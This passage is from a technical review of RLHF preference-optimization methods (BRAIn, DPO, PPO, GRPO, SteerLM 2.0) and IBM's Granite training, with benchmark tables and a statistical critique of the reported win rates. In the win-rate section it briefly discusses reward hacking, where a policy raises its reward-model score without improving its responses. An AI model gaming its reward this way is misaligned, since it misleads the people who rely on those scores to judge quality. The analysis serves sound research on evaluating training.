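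The reverse KL also relies more on the reward model. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate reward model matters more for PPO and EXO, since both concentrate on the highest peaks of the target. If the reward model wrongly favors one type of response, a policy that settles on that type will rarely produce any other. The argument for the reverse KL is strongest when the user needs one answer and the reward model is reliable.

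### Falling likelihoods and fixed data

DPO's loss, like BRAIn's, does not change when the probabilities of all the sampled responses fall by the same factor. During DPO training, the preferred and rejected responses often both become less likely.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute this to the normalizing constant Z(x), which cancels out of DPO's loss. In their example, a model starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for responses A, B and C, and the only training example is one in which B is preferred to A. Training can satisfy this preference by making both A and B less likely, as long as A falls further. The lost probability then goes to C, which nobody has evaluated.

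Their remedy is a penalty on any change in the combined probability of the two responses, after adjusting for length:

λ ( log [ (q̄(y_w) + q̄(y_l)) / (p̄(y_w) + p̄(y_l)) ] )²,

where q̄ and p̄ are the length-normalized probabilities under the policy and the SFT model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with length-normalized DPO and this penalty, won 25.0% of comparisons on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, compared with 21.7% after ordinary DPO. Its average on seven knowledge and reasoning tests rose 3.0 points above the original model's, whereas DPO had lowered it by 3.3. They also found that a few tokens account for much of the lost likelihood. The token that lost most in each response typically fell by about 10 in log-probability, while most tokens changed by less than 2.5. This helps explain why DPO can improve a model's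 writing even as whole responses from the training data become less likely.

Chen and colleagues address the problem with a second loss, NCA, which uses each response's log-ratio on its own instead of relative to the group. On mathematics, coding and reasoning, DPO lowered the average score of a Mixtral-8×7B model from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9.

BRAIn's refreshed proposal and soft targets are both partial safeguards. The soft targets stop pushing the log-ratios apart once their difference matches the reward gap. It is unclear how well these safeguards work, because Pandey and colleagues measured win rates but not the likelihood of sampled responses.

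Nguyen and colleagues show a further weakness of methods that never refresh their data. DPO's loss acts like a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the SFT model. Further away, training on the old pairs can lower the probability of both responses and raise the probability of text outside the data. They multiply each pair's loss by q_θ/p for both responses, capped to limit the variance, so that the old pairs can be used in place of samples from the current policy.

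In their summarization tests with a KL coefficient of 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version avoided the decline and stayed closer to the SFT model. On Anthropic HH, it raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 71.1% to 74.0%. Part of the benefit resembles early stopping, because the weights shrink as the policy moves away from the old responses. Weighting adds almost no computation, but unlike BRAIn's new samples, it can't be used to check whether the text the policy now prefers is good.

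### Distribution matching for reasoning models

The choice of divergence has become important again in training reasoning models, where a program often marks each answer right or wrong. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such training improves the model's first attempt but often makes its answers less varied, so that with many attempts the trained model sometimes solves fewer problems than the original. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers.

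With a right-or-wrong reward, BRAIn's posterior is simply the original model restricted to correct answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train toward this target with a family of divergences that runs from the forward KL at s = 0 to the reverse KL as s approaches 1. Their weight for each response is

(target probability / policy probability)^(1−s) − 1.

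If a correct answer has a hundredth of the probability it should have, its weight is 99 at s = 0, 9 at s = 0.5 and about 0.6 at s = 0.9. The forward KL (s = 0) therefore raises the probability of such answers most strongly, but its weights are large and noisy. To control the variance, Kruszewski and colleagues cap the weights and subtract the average weight of the other responses to the same prompt. BRAIn needs no cap because self-normalization limits its weights.

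They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, where a computer can check every proof. Settings near the forward KL solved the most theorems within 256 attempts, while settings near the reverse KL did best on the first attempt. This fits both sides of the dispute over EXO, because the better KL direction depends on whether the user will draw one answer or many.

With such a strict target, the reverse KL is also infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer nonzero probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that as the penalty shrinks, the usual RLHF target approaches the restricted model in forward KL, but its reverse KL stays infinite. Ji and colleagues had the same problem with hard preference labels and had to give the losing response a small positive weight.

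The method closest to BRAIn is in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which compares the policy with a reward-based target within each group of samples. It approximates the forward KL with a mean squared error, needs no learned estimate of Z(x), and adds the result to GRPO's reward objective. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead keeps reward maximization and changes only the penalty that ties the policy to the original model. Its forward KL averages over the original model's samples, so it does not need importance weights. This method improved results for both single and repeated attempts. *FlowRL* (2025) uses flow balancing, which trains the policy together with an estimate of the normalizing constant. On mathematics tests, its average score was 10.0% higher than GRPO's and 5.1% higher than PPO's.

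## Results on summarization and dialogue, and later use

Pandey and colleagues compared BRAIn with three methods from the DPO family on one summarization task and one dialogue task. BRAIn outperformed them on both, clearly in dialogue and more narrowly in summarization. Within the same year, NVIDIA adapted BRAIn's gradient for a 70-billion-parameter model, and IBM used BRAIn as one stage in training its Granite models.

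### Tasks, models and baselines

In the summarization task, the model writes a short summary of a Reddit post. The dataset, TL;DR, consists of posts whose writers added their own summaries, which serve as references. Pandey and colleagues started from a public SFT model that CarperAI had trained on these pairs, and used CarperAI's reward model. That reward model was trained on human comparisons of summaries by a different SFT model, so its training text differed somewhat from the summaries it scored here.

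The dialogue task uses Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. Each conversation ends with two alternative replies, and the reply a human rater preferred is the reference. The SFT model is a 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on the preferred replies. The reward model is GPT-J, an older open model, fine-tuned on part of the same dataset.

DPO trained directly on the human-labeled pairs in each dataset. The other baselines used the reward model to label 16 pairs of responses per prompt. DPO-sft sampled its pairs from the SFT model, while Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) used rejection sampling to draw them approximately from the optimal policy. BRAIn compared all 32 of its responses at once. Pandey and colleagues trained each method for 10,000 steps and kept whichever of the ten checkpoints most often beat the reference on validation prompts.

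### Win rates against the reference

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each method's response beat the reference, according to the training reward model and to Mixtral.

| Task and grader | DPO | DPO-sft | RSO | BRAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, training reward model | 54.6 | 87.4 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
| Anthropic HH, Mixtral | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 74.4 |
| TL;DR, training reward model | 86.7 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 95.2 |
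| TL;DR, Mixtral | 60.3 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 64.7 |

In Mixtral's evaluations, BRAIn leads the best baseline by about 7 points on dialogue and 4 on summarization. The error bars are at most 1.4 points, so test-set sampling alone is unlikely to explain either lead.

The training reward model puts DPO-sft 33 points ahead of DPO on dialogue, but Mixtral rates the two as equal. DPO-sft was trained on labels from the same reward model that later graded it. Pandey and colleagues take the discrepancy as a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through features that do not improve its responses. Since Mixtral did not rate DPO-sft lower than DPO, the extra reward may have been useless but harmless. Under either interpretation, Mixtral's ratings are the better guide to quality.

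Some of BRAIn's extra reward may also not reflect better responses. Compared with DPO-sft on dialogue, BRAIn triples the odds of beating the reference according to the training reward model, but raises them by only about 45% according to Mixtral. Noise in Mixtral's judgments would also shrink the second figure, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the extra reward is spurious.

RSO was trained on responses from approximately the same distribution that BRAIn targets, yet Mixtral scored it within one point of DPO-sft on both tasks, well inside the error bars. Better samples evidently did not help much while the loss still used them only as winners and losers. This agrees with the stepwise ablation, where comparing the whole group of responses at once brought the largest gain.

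Mixtral's instructions for judging the dialogue task are a weak point. They list correctness and helpfulness as criteria but omit harm, even though the dataset is named for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A model could therefore score higher by becoming more willing to answer dangerous requests. Mixtral also may not follow its instruction to ignore response length, and readers can't check this because the paper doesn't report the lengths.

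### Reward at a given distance from the SFT model

A policy can usually get more reward by moving further from the SFT model, so a higher win rate might only mean that BRAIn moved further. To test this, Pandey and colleagues trained BRAIn at several temperatures and DPO-sft at several KL coefficients, and saved several checkpoints from each run. For every checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 prompts, generated eight responses to each, and computed the average reward and the average of log q_θ(y|x) − log p(y|x), which estimates the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives the KL-reward frontier, the highest reward each method achieves at each divergence.

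BRAIn earned much more reward than DPO-sft at the same KL divergence, and lowering DPO-sft's KL coefficient did not bring it to BRAIn's highest rewards at any setting. The paper does not state the KL coefficient used for the DPO baselines in the main table. A poor choice could have lowered DPO-sft's results there, but it cannot explain a deficit across the whole range of coefficients.

In theory, the SFT model reweighted by exp(r/γ) earns the highest possible reward for its distance from the SFT model, so a perfect optimizer would trace the upper limit on this plot as γ changes. The plot shows that DPO-sft falls short of this limit, but because the limit itself isn't plotted, it doesn't show how close BRAIn comes. The vertical axis is the training reward model's score, so a policy that exploited that model's errors would look better on this plot.

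### Head-to-head results from GPT-4

Pandey and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare BRAIn's responses directly with each baseline's on 500 prompts per task. The last column below is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, with a 95% margin of error calculated from the published percentages.

| Task and opponent | BRAIn wins | Ties | BRAIn loses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, DPO | 44.0 | 31.6 | 21.4 | 22.6 ± 6.8 |
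| Anthropic HH, DPO-sft | 45.4 | 34.4 | 20.2 | 25.2 ± 6.7 |
| Anthropic HH, RSO | 44.2 | 35.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 ± 6.7 |
| TL;DR, DPO | 42.1 | 19.6 | 38.3 | 3.8 ± 7.9 |
| TL;DR, DPO-sft | 45.2 | 18.9 | 35.9 | 9.3 ± 7.9 |
| TL;DR, RSO | 45.1 | 17.6 | 37.3 | 7.8 ± 7.9 |

On dialogue, BRAIn wins about twice as often as it loses. The DPO row adds up to only 97%, but counting the missing 3% as losses would still leave a difference of 19.6 points.

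The summarization results are much weaker. To find the margin, count each win as +1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, the variance of one verdict is

w + l − (w − l)².

For the comparison with DPO on TL;DR, the variance is 0.421 + 0.383 − 0.038² ≈ 0.803. The standard error over 500 prompts is √(0.803/500) ≈ 0.040, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 times that, or 7.9 percentage points. The true difference could plausibly be between about −4 and +12 points, so this comparison does not show that GPT-4 prefers BRAIn's summaries to DPO's. The difference between BRAIn and RSO is also just within the margin of error, while the difference between BRAIn and DPO-sft is outside it.

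The published figure of 42.1% would equal 210.5 of the 500 prompts, so GPT-4 cannot have returned exactly one usable verdict for each prompt. It may have judged each pair twice, perhaps with the order of the responses swapped. Even if the two verdicts were independent, the margin of error would shrink only to about 5.6 points, which is still more than BRAIn's lead over DPO.

Based on Mixtral's verdicts, BRAIn most likely has a real but modest advantage on summarization. Mixtral judged the full test set, about 6,600 posts as estimated from the error bars, and BRAIn's 4.5-point lead over DPO there is well beyond sampling error. The GPT-4 evaluation would have needed about 2,100 prompts to distinguish a 3.8-point difference from zero.

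### Limits of the experiments

The comparison with DPO is uneven because DPO trained on a fixed set of human-labeled pairs, while the other methods had 32 newly generated responses per prompt and a reward model to score them. DPO's results therefore reflect its data as well as its loss. DPO-sft and RSO are fairer comparisons, although BRAIn also had the advantage of refreshing its proposal. BRAIn's extra sampling requires more computation, and the paper does not report training times.

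No human rater judged any of the responses, and the policies were small by the standards of 2024.

The most important omission is a comparison with PPO, which Pandey and colleagues did not run on either task, even though BRAIn's target is the optimal policy for the objective that PPO optimizes. BRAIn's better results than DPO don't show that it would also beat PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO in all their experiments, which covered dialogue and code generation. Their 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO scored 22.4% on competitive programming problems, compared with 16.4% for the larger AlphaCode, when each system could submit ten programs chosen from a thousand.

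PPO needed careful tuning to perform this well. Xu and colleagues attribute its performance to large batches, a reference model that slowly follows the policy, and normalized advantages, which are estimates of how much better a response did than expected. PPO may therefore have lost to DPO in some published comparisons because it was poorly tuned.

They argue on theoretical grounds that every policy PPO can reach after fitting a reward model also minimizes DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima PPO cannot reach. In their example, the SFT model gives two responses a probability of 50% each and a third response 0%, and the only training pair prefers the first response to the second. As in the example from Im and colleagues, the third response can gain probability even though it isn't in the training pair. A policy that gives it 90% and the first response 10% has the lowest possible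 DPO loss, but PPO rules this policy out because the KL penalty would be infinite.

The example requires the SFT model to give the third response a probability of exactly zero, which an ordinary language model does not do. If the probability is positive, the reward model could wrongly give the untested response a high score, and PPO could then favor it too. The methods still differ in practice because PPO generates such responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO's loss never includes them. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the training data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

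Like PPO, BRAIn generates new responses and scores them with a reward model, so the case that Xu and colleagues make against DPO does not directly apply to it. But their results mean that BRAIn could still lose to well-tuned PPO despite its lead of 4 to 7 points over DPO. In tests by Ji and colleagues, PPO did beat a close relative of BRAIn on TL;DR.

### SteerLM 2.0

A few months later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA ran both PPO and SteerLM 2.0, a training method with the same gradient as BRAIn. Their paper, *HelpSteer2*, introduced SteerLM 2.0 and a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs. Human raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team trained a reward model to predict these five scores, and SteerLM 2.0 trains a language model to write responses that match the scores a developer requests.

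The target again comes from Bayes' rule. If a stands for the requested scores, then

P(y|a,x) ∝ P(a|x,y) P(y|x),

where P(y|x) is an SFT model and P(a|x,y) is the probability that response y deserves the scores a. The reward model predicts single numbers, so Wang and colleagues convert each one into a probability distribution. They rescale the prediction to a number r between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on that interval, with parameters 24r and 24 − 24r. A prediction of 0.75 becomes a distribution with mean 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The Bradley-Terry model plays no part, so SteerLM 2.0 is an example of fitting the target to a different kind of reward model, as BRAIn's derivation allows. Unlike BRAIn, it gives the requested scores to the policy as an input.

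The gradient has the same form as BRAIn's, and Wang and colleagues cite BRAIn for the variance reduction and for the divergence behind the estimate. They used 20,000 prompts with ten responses each and ran two rounds, the second with samples from the improved policy. The table compares versions of Llama 3 70B on MT-Bench (out of 10), TruthfulQA (a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy), AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena Hard (a set of difficult prompts, many of them about coding).

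| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 has the best MT-Bench score, but DPO leads on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO leads on AlpacaEval 2. Comparing SteerLM with SteerLM 2.0 best isolates the new training step, which added 0.11 on MT-Bench. Changes on the other tests were small or within the error bars. The MT-Bench gain is doubtful evidence of improvement, because Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose among checkpoints.

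The paper suggests that BRAIn suits MT-Bench because the benchmark's prompts each contain several requirements. Ten similar responses to the same prompt differ in small mistakes, and training on the whole group can teach the model which details matter. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by varying the group size.

### IBM's Granite models

In October 2024, IBM released the Granite 3.0 models, which have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and a license that permits commercial use. *Granite 3.0 Language Models* reports that IBM aligned them with best-of-N sampling, PPO and BRAIn. In the best-of-N stage, the model generated 64 responses to each prompt, reward models ranked them, and IBM then trained the model on the best. PPO ran for 1,000 updates. BRAIn ran until it had used all the data, and it refreshed its proposal every 100 steps, compared with every 250 in the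 original experiments.

The technical report is inconsistent about the order of the three training steps. The main text lists best-of-N, then PPO, then a short BRAIn run, while a figure caption lists BRAIn, PPO, then best-of-N. The main text is probably right, because another paragraph also describes best-of-N as the first step. The order could affect the result because PPO minimizes the reverse KL and tends to concentrate on a few kinds of response. Running BRAIn after PPO might restore some variety, which PPO might remove if it came second.

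IBM says that the combination performed better than any single method but gives no figures for this in its account of the alignment stage, so BRAIn's share of the improvement is unknown. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.22 on MT-Bench, nearly the same as Llama 3.1 8B at 8.21, and that score also reflects Granite's pre-training, fine-tuning data and merging of several trained models.

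The rewards were some distance from the Bradley-Terry model in BRAIn's derivation. IBM collected no human ratings of Granite's responses and relied on three automatic signals instead:

- a model that predicts the five HelpSteer2 scores, combined into one number;
- a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on a million preference pairs;
- the difference between the log-probabilities that the 8-billion and 2-billion-parameter Granite SFT models give a response.

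For BRAIn, IBM normalized each signal by its mean and standard deviation, then averaged them. This average no longer estimates the log-odds that people prefer one response to another. BRAIn can still train toward the SFT model reweighted by this score, but the Bayesian argument no longer fixes the scale of the reward, so the temperature has to be tuned like any other setting.

According to *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, IBM trained its later 2026 models with a different method, on-policy GRPO with a modified loss called DAPO. Training used 16 responses per prompt from the current policy, so it did not need BRAIn's correction for responses sampled from an older proposal. It ran in four stages: a mixture of domains such as mathematics, science and database queries; RLHF on general conversation; a short stage on the model's identity and the limits of its knowledge; and mathematics again.

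The RLHF stage used a single multilingual reward model and raised AlpacaEval scores by about 19 points over the SFT models. It also lowered mathematics scores, but the last stage more than made up the loss. IBM does not mention BRAIn or explain the change of method. Much of the new training was on tasks with checkable answers, for which GRPO was already common.

Granite 4.2, the next release, added step-by-step reasoning before the final answer. IBM's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes a first phase of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, coding and tool use, which combined checkable rewards with reward models. IBM then trained the 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions on software engineering, terminal work and search. The training also included RLHF. The announcement does not name the algorithm used in any of these phases or mention BRAIn.
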